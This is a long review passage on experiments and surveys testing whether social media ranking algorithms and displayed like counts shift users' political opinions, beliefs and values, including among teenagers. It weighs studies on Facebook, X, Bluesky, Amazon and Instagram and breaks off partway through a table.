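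Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced the usual ranked feed on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological one for three months. People spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. But the researchers detected no change in political knowledge, in how far apart people were on the issues, or in affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other.

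Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested whether echo chambers make people more extreme. For three months, they demoted everything in the treated group's feeds from friends, groups and pages that shared the user's politics. These sources supplied 36.2% of what treated users saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group. The 23,377 participants then answered questions covering eight political attitudes, including ideological extremity and affective polarization. None changed measurably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Treated users were, however, more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they did see.

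Other experiments in the project gave similar results. Iyer describes one that removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. This cut the political news they saw but had no detectable effect on polarization. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that removing political adverts for six weeks before the election had no detectable effect on polarization, turnout or opinions of the candidates.

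Nyhan and colleagues suggest some ordinary reasons for these results. Posts about politics made up only 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw, people also hear about politics from television and friends, and minds are hard to change during a bitter election campaign. The experiments also had flaws. People with a chronological feed still saw posts that their friends had found through the usual ranking. Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking during the chronological-feed experiment, so the control group didn't have an ordinary feed.

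Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who leaked thousands of internal documents, raised a more basic objection about when the experiments began. She argued that by autumn 2020 thousands of users had already joined huge groups whose posts would fill their feeds however the feeds were ordered (Stars and Stripes, 2023). For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues only reduced people's exposure to like-minded posts in their experiment, and they warned that increasing it might do more harm than reducing it did good.

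### Switching X's algorithm on

Testing that objection requires people who aren't already using the algorithm. In 2023, X let users choose between "For You", its algorithmic feed, and "Following", which was then chronological. About a quarter of active users in one sample had chosen "Following". In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this split to run two experiments at once, without X's help.

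The researchers recruited American users through the polling company YouGov and asked which feed each person normally used. They then randomly assigned everyone to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, from July to September. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 1,206 had started on the chronological feed and 3,759 on the algorithmic one. Roughly half of each group had to switch, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on for chronological users and of turning it off for algorithmic users.

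The table gives both effects in standard deviations. The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals, the ranges within which the true effects probably lie.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement with X | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 |
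| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | 0.01 |
| All policy and news opinions combined | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

People who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more and became more conservative on every set of opinions the researchers measured. They gave higher priority to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, which Republicans tend to consider important. But they were no more likely to identify as Republicans, and their feelings about the two parties didn't move further apart.

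Several of the confidence intervals come close to zero, so the individual results are less certain than the combined one. The sample was also too small to compare kinds of user reliably. When the researchers split it by party anyway, the change seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved.

### Why switching it off changed nothing

If the algorithm's influence lasted only while people used it, those who switched it off should have become less conservative by about 0.12 s.d. on the combined measure. The estimate was instead a shift of 0.02 s.d. in the conservative direction, with a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, inferred from the p-value. A shift of 0.12 s.d. away from conservatism is therefore very unlikely.

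The raw figures from the four groups show the pattern more plainly.

| | Chronological throughout | Switched to algorithm | Switched to chronological | Algorithm throughout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average share of priorities in common with Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 44.3% | 43.3% |
| Considered the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 22.4% | 23.4% |
| Did not view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 40.2% | 41.0% |
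| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 10.0% | 9.8% |

The people who weren't using the algorithm when the study began and stayed off it differed from every other group. Those who started using it had views much like those of existing users after seven weeks, while existing users who stopped for seven weeks kept roughly the same views.

Gauthier and colleagues' main explanation is that the algorithm changes whom people follow. X's ranking showed people posts by strangers, including political activists, and some users followed them. Those users still see posts from these accounts when they go back to a chronological feed. Suppose someone follows 100 accounts that each post once a day, and the algorithm leads her to follow five activists who each post ten times a day. Her chronological feed will then contain 150 posts a day, a third of them by activists she might never have found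 on her own.

The researchers found some direct evidence for this. Turning the algorithm on made people more likely to follow conservative activists, by 0.18 s.d. (0.05 to 0.32), but had no clear effect on whether they followed liberals or news outlets. If these users had gone back to the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points (60%) higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. This estimate is rough because only 599 participants provided their feeds at the end of the study.

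New follows probably can't explain everything. Only an extra 3.7% of users followed any conservative account after the algorithm was turned on. If they alone had produced the average shift of 0.12 s.d., they would have had to move by more than 3 s.d. each, which is hardly believable. However, this count misses people who already followed one conservative account and added several more. People may also have changed their minds first and then looked for accounts that agreed with them. Some opinions may simply last once people have formed them.

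The two starting groups may also have reacted differently because they contained different kinds of people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for these differences didn't remove the asymmetry. But people who change a default setting may also differ in ways no survey recorded, such as wanting more control over what they read.

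### What is left of the Facebook results

Almost everyone in the Meta experiments had used a ranked feed for years. If X's pattern holds on Facebook, the ranking could have influenced their opinions long before 2020, and three months without it wouldn't have reversed the effect. Switching to a chronological feed didn't change people's views on average, which is good evidence that switching is a poor remedy but much weaker evidence that ranking never affected those views.

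This is a reason to doubt the reassuring reading of the Meta studies, but it doesn't establish the alarming one, because nobody has switched Facebook's algorithm on for people who weren't used to it. The explanation based on follows also fits some of the Meta experiments better than others. Nyhan and colleagues showed people less from the like-minded friends, groups and pages they had already chosen, and people's attitudes still didn't change. They also found no sign that the effect depended on how long someone had been on Facebook.

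### Changing how much hostility people see

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) targeted posts expressing partisan animosity. In their 2024 preprint, they propose that algorithms make people dislike the other party by showing them polarizing posts. If so, the earlier experiments may have changed people's exposure to such posts too little to affect their views. For example, in Nyhan and colleagues' study, the share of uncivil posts fell only from 3.15% to 2.81%.

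Piccardi and colleagues changed the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and a browser extension moved them up or down. Moving them down reduced affective polarization by about 2.1 points on a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

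Ten days is short enough for the result to be a passing mood. A larger team ran a similar experiment for six months. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, invited researchers to submit ranking algorithms that might do some social good, chose three of the entries and added two of their own. They then randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to one of these five rankers or to a control group with the platforms' usual feeds. A browser extension applied the ranker to Facebook, X and Reddit from autumn 2024 to February 2025. The rankers worked as follows:

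- Uprank Bridging moved up posts and comments that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced some political posts with ones that defied the usual image of Democrats or Republicans.
- Diverse Approval replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected average supporters of both parties to find valuable and interesting.
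- Add News inserted posts from 95 credible news sources with varied politics, matched to the user's interests.

Unlike the feeds that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues had built from people's own values, these served goals that the researchers had picked.

Taken together, the five rankers reduced affective polarization by 0.027 s.d., including a 1.5-point drop in the gap between the two thermometer ratings. People became slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own. All five estimates were reductions, but only those for Add News (0.044 s.d.) and the ranker that demoted toxic posts (0.042 s.d.) were statistically significant individually.

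Time spent fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit but rose by 19 on X, so reducing hostility doesn't always reduce time spent on a platform. Users reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly those with Add News or Challenging Stereotypes. They showed no detectable change in well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party, or support for political violence. Their general trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

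The polarization result isn't very secure by itself. The team named ten main outcomes in advance, and if these were independent and there were no real effects, there would be a 40% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% test. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, although the researchers found no sign that dropping out affected some groups more than others. The result is more credible because it resembles that of Piccardi and colleagues, who studied different people and a different ranker.

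### How big is a tenth of a standard deviation?

Suppose users' opinions on a question follow a bell curve and half of users would say yes. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations towards yes, about what switching on X's algorithm produced, would raise that share to 54%. A shift of 0.03 standard deviations, about what the five rankers produced, would raise it to 51.2%. For a view that only 20% of users hold, the same shifts would raise the share to 22.9% and 20.9%.

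Nobody would notice a change of this size in a friend. It might matter across a country, where four percentage points can decide an election, but Gauthier and colleagues didn't measure votes and found no change in party loyalty. The average would also be the same whether everyone's views moved by a tenth of a standard deviation, or one person in ten moved by a full standard deviation and the rest didn't change. The second case would be much more worrying for the people whose views moved.

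*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's paper on the five rankers, acknowledges that 0.03 s.d. is small. But it points out that affective polarization in the US has risen by about 0.6 points a year for four decades, so a drop of 1.5 points undoes two and a half years of it. The paper predicts a bigger effect if a platform adopted such a ranker, because the study's extension worked only on desktop computers, and because politicians and journalists might start to write for the new algorithm. The first reason is reasonable, since people do most of their scrolling on phones, but how politicians would respond is a guess.

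Small effects also complicate the comparison with the Meta studies. For most of the attitudes that Nyhan and colleagues measured, their exploratory bounds did not rule out an effect of 0.03 s.d. But they calculated that they could have detected an effect on affective polarization as small as 0.019 s.d. They most likely found none because showing people fewer like-minded sources is a different treatment from showing them less hostility.

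### Misjudging other people's views

A feed could affect what people believe about other people's opinions without affecting their own. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment in which William Brady and colleagues tested this on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, 2,000 Democrats and Republicans each used one of three feeds. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one made extreme and very frequent posters less prominent.

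Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage before the election and nearly 80% more after it. Its users came to think that people in their network were more hostile to the other party. They also misjudged what their network considered acceptable, though in an unexpected direction. They thought others were less tolerant of toxic posts than they really were, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026). (Northwestern's release quotes Brady as describing the opposite error, but Kellogg's account includes an explanation. Toxic posts often start arguments, so a reader may conclude that most people object to them.)

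The users did not become significantly more likely to post, like or share outraged or toxic material. According to a summary of the published paper, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, the researchers also detected no shift towards more extreme positions on issues. Only 13.6% of participants ever engaged with a toxic post, and the most active 5% accounted for three-quarters of that engagement.

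People may eventually adopt the views they think everyone around them holds, so a distorted picture of others could be an early stage of a change in their own views. There was no evidence of such a change within eight weeks. The third feed contained less outrage than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more.

### Five ways to choose three posts

A new ranking on a real platform changes hundreds of posts a day in ways that are hard to trace. In *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024; fuller version 2026) reduced the feed to three posts. They first had about 500 Americans vote up or down on 72 short arguments about six topics. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs on each topic, read three of the arguments, and stated their beliefs again. Three topics were predictions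 that the researchers could later check, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest on record. The other three were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity.

Each person saw posts that one of five rules had selected:

| Rule | Posts selected |
| --- | --- |
| Random | Any three |
| Engagement | Most votes of either kind |
| Personalised engagement | Most upvotes from the reader's own political side |
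| Bridging | Most even balance of liberal and conservative upvotes |
| "Intelligence" | Upvoted by the other side and passed over by the reader's own |

People rated the personalised posts as the most insightful and gave them the most upvotes, but those posts left them with less accurate beliefs and less agreement than posts chosen by any other rule. The same gap between appeal and benefit recurs in the research on stated preferences, but here a factual test measured the benefit.

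The alternatives had mixed results. Bridging produced more agreement than personalised engagement in 65% of comparisons, but usually less than picking posts at random. The "intelligence" rule led to more accurate beliefs than the random, personalised and bridging rules, but much less accurate beliefs than plain engagement ranking. The popular claim that engagement ranking misleads people is therefore too broad. In this experiment, beliefs were most accurate under plain engagement ranking, which counted everyone's votes, and least accurate under personalised engagement ranking, which counted only votes from the reader's own side.

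The researchers describe some of these effects as large, at half a standard deviation or more, but they aren't comparable with the 0.1 from X because Burton and colleagues compared randomly drawn groups of 100 people, not individuals. Averages of 100 people vary only about a tenth as much as individuals do, so a gap of 0.5 between group averages could correspond to 0.05 or less between individuals. The accuracy results also depend heavily on which arguments happened to be right, since there were only three predictions to check. And people gave their second answer immediately after reading, so we don't know whether they still believed it the next day. A team member told the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, for *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026), that they had deliberately started with highly simplified algorithms.

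### Engagement ranking or one platform's politics?

Gauthier and colleagues compared X's algorithm with a chronological feed, but the two differed in more than their use of engagement to rank posts. The algorithm raised the share of conservative posts from 14.6% to 17.1% and cut the share from news organisations from 26.7% to 11.3%. It also added posts by strangers. Any of these changes could have shifted people's opinions, as could a decision by the company to favour particular accounts.

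Elon Musk had owned X for more than six months when the experiment began, and Gauthier and colleagues say their results depend partly on the owner's preferences. But Musk can't be the whole explanation, because an earlier study they cite found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, years before he bought the platform. The algorithm may have favoured conservative posts because they drew more responses. The same formula might move opinions to the left on a platform where liberal activists got more replies, though no one has run that experiment.

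Engagement ranking doesn't consistently increase or decrease the amount of political content people see. Facebook's chronological feed in 2020 contained more political content than its ranked feed, but the chronological feeds on X and Bluesky contained less than the ranked ones. This may be because Facebook was ranking a different supply of posts and had already spent years adjusting its ranking weights.

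The Bluesky experiment is the best test of engagement ranking itself, because the researchers built the algorithm and no platform owner could interfere. The algorithm amplified outrage and made other people seem more hostile, but didn't detectably change users' own positions. Bluesky's users lean left, so the result may not apply elsewhere. In Burton and colleagues' experiment, which was also free of owner interference, a personalised engagement rule did change beliefs, at least for a few minutes.

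People who switched on X's algorithm didn't feel more hostile to the other party. This is puzzling because Milli and colleagues found that X's ranking promoted posts hostile to the other party, and Piccardi and colleagues found that demoting such posts reduced affective polarization. Perhaps the algorithm adds too little hostility to have a measurable effect, whereas Piccardi and colleagues moved every hostile post they could identify. X's ranking may also have changed between the studies.

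### Opinions moved and party loyalty didn't

Opinions about Zelensky concern one person in one war, and most Americans had none a few years earlier. People have usually belonged to a party for much longer and think of it as part of who they are. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is why partisanship and affective polarization stayed the same over seven weeks while views on the news shifted. Basic values such as security or care for others are probably at least as stable as party loyalty, so a change in opinions is weak evidence of a change in values. For instance, users could have turned against the investigations into Trump just because their feeds persuaded them that the investigations were a political attack.

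Policy priorities come closer to values, since they concern what people think matters most. People who switched to X's algorithm gave more weight to crime and immigration, which could mean that they came to value security more. Epstein and colleagues later found that security was one of the values X amplified, which is consistent with this explanation. But people may also rank crime higher because they have just read a lot about it. The survey can't distinguish the two explanations because it didn't include a values questionnaire.

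The other experiments didn't measure values either. The researchers designed them to measure changes in political attitudes, beliefs about other people or time spent. The main surveys on Facebook and X and in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge also took place while people still had the altered feeds, so they couldn't show whether any effect would last afterwards. Some studies follow people for longer, but few of them randomly assign a ranking. Gauthier and colleagues' design would suit a study of value drift if researchers added a short values questionnaire to its surveys and repeated the questionnaire some months later.

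## Have users' values been observed to change over months and years?

A few research teams have measured people's values more than once while recording how heavily they used social media or smartphones. None has shown that a platform's metrics changed those values. To show that, researchers would need to measure values repeatedly, make a fair comparison, find a lasting change and link it to the metric. The studies that measured values didn't assign anyone at random, and they recorded overuse in general, not exposure to like counts or a particular ranking. Other researchers have run experiments that varied displayed numbers and rankings, but they measured ratings and hours of use instead of values.

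The comparison matters because values can shift within a year for many reasons. *Values mediated emotional adjustment by emotion regulation* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2023) reports surveys of 863 senior school students in Shanghai and Qingdao in 2019 and again in 2020. Self-transcendence values, such as caring for others, became less important to the students, and self-enhancement values, such as achievement, became more important. According to Schwartz's circle, these values should move in opposite directions when they really change. But the study was about loneliness and depression, not platform use. The students' values may have changed because they were a year older, exams were closer or a pandemic had begun.

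### How earlier answers can predict later ones

Researchers who can't run an experiment often use a cross-lagged design. They measure platform use and values in the same people at two or more times. They then ask whether earlier use predicts later values among people who started with similar values, and whether earlier values predict later use among people who started with similar use. With two surveys, the equations are:

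later values = a × earlier values + b × earlier use + error

later use = c × earlier use + d × earlier values + error

If b is well away from zero and d isn't, use probably came first. When all the scores are in standard deviations, b depends on three correlations:

b = (r₁ − r₂ × r₃) / (1 − r₃²)

Here r₁ is the correlation between earlier use and later values, r₂ between earlier and later values, and r₃ between earlier use and earlier values.

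This is better than a single survey, which can't show what came first, but it doesn't rule out a common cause. Suppose anxious people tend to overuse their phones and to be materialistic, but neither tendency affects the other. Anxiety is stable, so phone use has a correlation of 0.3 with materialism whether researchers measure them in the same year or a year apart. Each measure has a correlation of 0.6 with itself a year later. Then b = (0.3 − 0.6 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.09) = 0.13, and d is also 0.13. The analysis would wrongly suggest that phone use and materialism each increase the other.

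The error arises because one questionnaire only roughly measures how materialistic someone usually is. Phone use is a further clue to the person's anxiety, and therefore to their next answer. Surveying more people would only make researchers more confident in the wrong result.

### Overuse of WeChat and concern for others

Li et al. (2025) used this design in *The longitudinal relationships of problematic social media use*, with 2,668 students at a university in Chongqing, China. In spring 2020 and again six months later, the students answered questions about their self-transcendence values and their excessive use of WeChat, a messaging and social media app. Students who overused WeChat more at the start had weaker self-transcendence values six months later, and students with weaker values at the start overused WeChat more later.

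Both correlations were small (−0.11). Li et al. included adaptation to university in their model. Without it, the formula gives an effect of −0.16 in each direction. A common cause could produce equal effects in both directions, as in the phone example.

The data also look odd. Values usually change slowly, so students' scores in the two surveys should be similar, but the correlation between them was only 0.05. The correlations for WeChat overuse and adaptation to university were 0.05 and 0.06. In the first survey, the average values score was 3.78 on a scale from 1 to 6, with a standard deviation of 2.27. If every student had scored exactly 1 or 6, the standard deviation would have been 2.48, so most of them must have scored close to one end or the other. Six months later, the average was 4.99 and the standard deviation only 0.88. It seems unlikely that so many students changed so much.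 A fault in the first survey, or in matching students' answers across the two surveys, would be a simpler explanation.

Even with sound data, this study would be weak evidence of value drift. Li et al. measured values twice, but two surveys can't show whether a change lasted. They also measured how far WeChat had taken over students' lives, which doesn't show whether a ranking, a visible score, or hours spent messaging friends caused any change in values.

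*Career Future Time Perspectives, Social Media Engagement, and the School-to-Work Transition* (2026) reports another two-wave survey. At one point in time, young adults who spent longer on social media were less oriented towards moving into working life, but the survey found no influence of social media use on this orientation over time.

### Media use and materialism

More of the research concerns materialism, the belief that owning things is central to success and happiness. Many of these studies surveyed people only once. *Social media usage as a predictor of materialism* (Puah and Law, 2024) surveyed 100 Malaysian students who averaged nearly six hours a day on social media, and found that use accounted for about 7% of the variation in materialism. *The Dark Side of Social Media* (Pellegrino, Abe and Shannon, 2022) surveyed 400 Thai users and assumed instead that materialism leads to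 more intense social media use and then to compulsive buying. An effect in either direction could explain the results of both surveys.

There is some stronger evidence that media content can change values. *Longitudinal Associations Between Materialism and Problematic Smartphone Use in Adolescence* (2026) cites a follow-up study by Opree and colleagues (2014), a quasi-experiment by Brand and Greenberg (1994) on adverts shown in classrooms, and research by Shrum and colleagues (2011). All three teams concluded that materialistic media or adverts can make people more materialistic. A feed could plausibly do the same, but the cause would be what people saw, and they could see the same adverts in a chronological feed with no like counts.

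The 2026 paper also reports the most informative long-run study of the question. The researchers surveyed 3,029 Chinese pupils, aged about 8 to 17 at the start, in April 2019, July 2020 and April 2021. Problematic smartphone use correlated with materialism at each survey, with coefficients between 0.45 and 0.51. In an ordinary cross-lagged analysis, each predicted an increase in the other.

The researchers then separated each pupil's usual levels from temporary ups and downs, to test whether pupils who used their phones more than was usual for them later became more materialistic than was usual for them. They found no such effect, and no effect of materialism on later phone use. Pupils whose usual phone use was high did tend to be more materialistic in general, with a correlation of 0.62. The researchers suspect that stable traits such as neuroticism, or long-lasting stress, cause both.

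That is a good reason to distrust simpler cross-lagged results, including those of Li et al., but it doesn't prove that phones have no effect. If a girl had become more materialistic because of her phone before April 2019 and then stayed that way, the analysis would treat her materialism as part of her usual level, so it would miss the kind of lasting change that counts as value drift. The surveys were also about a year apart, which could hide effects that come and go within weeks. And an ordinary cross-lagged model with direct links between the 2019 and 2021 answers fitted the data better than the separated model, and still found effects in both directions.

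Whichever model is right, the questionnaire was about smartphones, so a pupil could score highly because of games or messages without ever looking at a follower count.

### When a displayed rating changes people's own ratings

Experiments link preferences more clearly to a number on the screen. In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues asked 206 people to watch the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rate it from 1 to 5. Most were told that a recommender system had predicted their rating, but the prediction was made up and was always either 1.5 or 4.5. One group saw it before the episode, another saw it afterwards, and a third saw it beforehand but read that the system was in an early stage of development.

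| Prediction shown | Before watching | After watching | Before watching, system in development |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 2.78 | 2.88 | 2.83 |
| 4.5 | 3.48 | 3.43 | 3.08 |
| **Difference** | **0.70** | **0.55** | **0.25** |

People who saw no prediction gave an average rating of 3.22. When the system seemed reliable, the high prediction produced clearly higher ratings than the low one. When it was supposedly still in development, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

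In another experiment, 149 people saw genuine predictions that the researchers had left alone, raised by 1.5 points or lowered by 1.5 points. Again, those who saw raised predictions gave higher ratings than those who saw lowered ones. Finally, 61 people rated jokes alongside predictions that the researchers had altered by various amounts. On average, their ratings moved by 0.35 points for every point of alteration. The team published a fuller account in 2013 under the title *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*

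The experiments show that a displayed number can change the rating a person gives, but they are less convincing as evidence that it changes what the person likes. A prediction had about as much effect when people saw it after the episode as when they saw it beforehand, although by then it could no longer affect how much they had enjoyed watching. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the number probably influences people as they decide on a rating. Participants gave their ratings straight away, and nobody asked them again later.

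A related experiment did include a follow-up. In *Conformity to the opinions of other people* (Huang, Kendrick and Yu, 2014), students rated the attractiveness of faces and then saw a supposed average rating from a group of their peers. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Personal Judgments Are Swayed by Group Opinion, but Only for 3 Days*, the experiment used 280 photographs and an eight-point scale, and the supposed average usually differed from the student's own rating by one to three points. The students rated the faces again after one day, three days, a week or three months. Their ratings had moved towards the group's, but the effect lasted no more than three days.

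A change in people's opinions of faces over three days is too brief and too narrow to count as value drift. But people on a platform see new numbers every day, which could keep renewing a short-lived effect for as long as they use it. Participants in these experiments didn't see the numbers for long enough to show whether repeated exposure makes the effect last.

### Amazon readers who changed their minds

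Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, covers a much longer period, using Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. The question was whether Amazon's recommender system had made it harder for readers to change their preferences, as it might if the company profited from making people predictable. Rystrøm used a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, which works as follows:

1. For each period, multiply each rating a reader gives by how well the book fits a category, such as thrillers, and add up the results. The total represents the reader's preference for that category.
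2. Calculate the reader's normal range from recent periods, as the average plus or minus two standard deviations.
3. Count a change of preference when the reader goes from above this range to below it.
4. Add up the preference scores in between. The sum is the barrier.

Suppose a reader's score for thrillers is unusually high, then 6, 5 and 5, then unusually low. Her barrier is 16, the sum of the three middle scores. If her score had become unusually low right after the 6, her barrier would have been 6. A higher barrier is meant to reflect more effort to show the system that she has lost interest in thrillers.

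After adjusting for how many books people rated, Rystrøm found that the barrier grew by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over the two decades. The trend is statistically clear, but it is unclear whether Amazon's recommendations caused it, because the data contain only ratings and there is no comparison group. A reader who slowly tired of thrillers would have a high barrier even if Amazon had never recommended a book to her. Amazon's customers and catalogue also changed greatly over the period, and there are few observations from the early years.

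The sample is another serious problem. Rystrøm began with about 15 million users, kept those with more than 20 ratings, and could calculate a barrier for only 50,626, or about one in 300 of the original users. (Rystrøm gives the figure as 0.1%, which matches 50,626 as a share of the 51 million ratings.) These users were unusually active, and all of them had changed their preferences at least once by this definition. Any readers Amazon had trapped so thoroughly that they never changed would be missing from the results. Rystrøm acknowledges the sampling bias and says the study provides no "smoking gun".

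Even a sound result would show only that preferences for types of book had become harder to change, not that Amazon had changed them. A study of the film site MovieLens by Nguyen, Hui and colleagues (2014), which Rystrøm describes, did compare users who followed the site's recommendations with those who didn't, but like the Amazon study it didn't measure their values. The range of films that people saw narrowed slightly over time, but less for those who followed the recommendations.

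### The sleep reminders that kept people awake

The best evidence of a lasting effect comes from an experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026). For about a week in spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to persuade people to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was late. Between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., the platform raised these videos' ranking scores for a random 10% of its users, until each had received one.

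Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from this treated group with 100,000 from the rest. Only 18.5% of the treated users received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others. Yet across the whole treated group, late-night use was 14.75% higher during the campaign, and total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6% higher, but the difference in total use was undetectable after week six.

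Luo and colleagues think the recommender system caused the lasting effect. Some users evidently liked the celebrity videos, and the system seems to have updated its estimate of their tastes. After the campaign, it showed them slightly more videos about games, anime and sport, and fewer about books and current affairs. Their viewing of live streams, which this system didn't control, stayed the same.

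The changes in the feed look small compared with the effect on late-night use. Games rose from 3.92% of recommended videos to about 4.07%, and celebrity entertainment barely rose. Treated users also became more likely to watch the videos they were shown, in almost every category. Luo and colleagues attribute this to better video selection within each category, though they can't rule out that people had become more attached to the platform. Habit may also have played a part. The effect on late-night use lasted longest, as one would expect if some people had got used to staying up, but the data aren't enough to distinguish a new habit from a more appealing feed.

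The experiment provides no evidence that anything deeper than users' habits changed. The researchers did not measure values or well-being, and someone who watches gaming videos at two in the morning may care about sleep, work and family as much as before. Unlike the values surveys, the experiment used random assignment, but it tested a temporary boost to one kind of video, not the platform's usual ranking objective.

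It also reveals a problem for any long-run study that relies on behaviour. Two groups of users can keep behaving differently for months because the software has learned different things about them, even if the users have not changed. On X, the accounts that people followed may have preserved the algorithm's influence in a similar way. Putting both groups in the same environment, as Freitas-Groff proposes, could show whether the users themselves had changed. So could asking them about their values away from the app.

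## Are children's values more open to influence?

Most of the experiments on feeds and scores recruited adults, who had already spent decades working out what they cared about. A girl who joins Instagram at 11 is still working that out, and she sees a count of likes on every picture she posts. If platforms' metrics change anyone's values, they ought to change the values of children like her.

### Why children might be easier to influence

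Children's values are probably less settled than adults'. A 40-year-old who sees a follower count already cares about other things, such as a trade or a family, whereas a child may be deciding for the first time how much popularity matters. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese students' values changed within a year, but they didn't ask adults the same questions, so their results can't show that teenagers change more.

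Value drift is also harder to recognise in children because their values are unsettled. A boy who wants to be famous at 11 may lose interest by 13 for reasons unrelated to his phone, and a change that brief doesn't count as value drift. If he never had a stable set of values, researchers have no baseline for comparison, which is a moral problem as well as a practical one.

*Neural Reactivity to Social Reward* summarises research suggesting that people are more sensitive to peer approval in adolescence than before or after it, as friends replace family at the centre of their social lives. This sensitivity helps teenagers find a place among people their own age. Some teenagers are more sensitive than others, and one theory holds that the most sensitive are more open to both good and bad influences.

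If children are easier to influence mainly because their values are unsettled, the youngest users' values should be the easiest to change. If the main reason is sensitivity to peers, a 15-year-old's values should be easier to change than a 9-year-old's.

Likes can affect how teenagers respond to a picture. *The Developing Brain in the Digital Era*, a review, describes an experiment in which 34 people aged 13 to 18 lay in a brain scanner and looked at 148 photographs laid out as on Instagram, including 40 of their own. The researchers gave each photograph either 0–22 or 23–45 likes and told the teenagers that these came from earlier participants. Sherman, Payton and colleagues, who ran the experiment, reported in *The Power of the Like in Adolescence* (2016) that the teenagers were more likely to like a photograph that already had many likes. They may have admired it more or gone along with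 the crowd. The experiment included no adults, so it couldn't show that likes influence teenagers more than they influence adults.

### Comparing teenagers with adults

Lindström and colleagues suspected that likes would influence teenagers more than adults, but didn't know their users' ages. *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback* (da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues, 2024) applied the same reward-learning model to Instagram data that included estimated ages. It compared 7,718 users aged about 13 to 19 with 8,895 aged about 30 to 39, using their 1.7 million posts.

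The learning rate determines how much a user changes their pace of posting after getting more or fewer likes than expected. The teenagers' average was 44% higher than the adults', but people of the same age varied so widely that the difference was only 0.08 standard deviations. If learning rates followed a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen teenager would have a higher rate than a randomly chosen adult about 52% of the time.

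People with a high learning rate post again sooner after a success, but they also lose interest faster when the likes stop coming, so a high learning rate isn't quite the same as being hooked.

The teenagers didn't seem to find posting any easier than the adults did, so familiarity with the technology probably doesn't explain the result, but their audiences might. The teenagers got an average of 207 likes per post, compared with 97 for the adults, and da Silva Pinho and colleagues suggest that adults may have fewer followers, who are less typical of the people they know. A 15-year-old's likes may come from most of her class, while her mother's come from two cousins and a former colleague. If the mother's whole office followed her, she might care about likes as much as her daughter does.

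The data come from October 2014 to March 2015, before Instagram replaced its chronological feed with a ranked one, so the study is a fairly clean test of visible scores but can't show whether teenagers are more sensitive to ranking.

The same team then ran an experiment with 92 people aged 16 to 20 and 102 aged 30 to 40. For 14 minutes, participants could scroll through memes and post ones they chose from sets of six. A meme's score was the number of likes it had received from 40 people who rated the memes beforehand. Every meme on offer had 28–34 likes in the first seven minutes and 6–18 in the last seven. Participants rated their mood from 1 to 100 at the start, in the middle and at the end.

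| Average change in mood | Aged 16–20 | Aged 30–40 |
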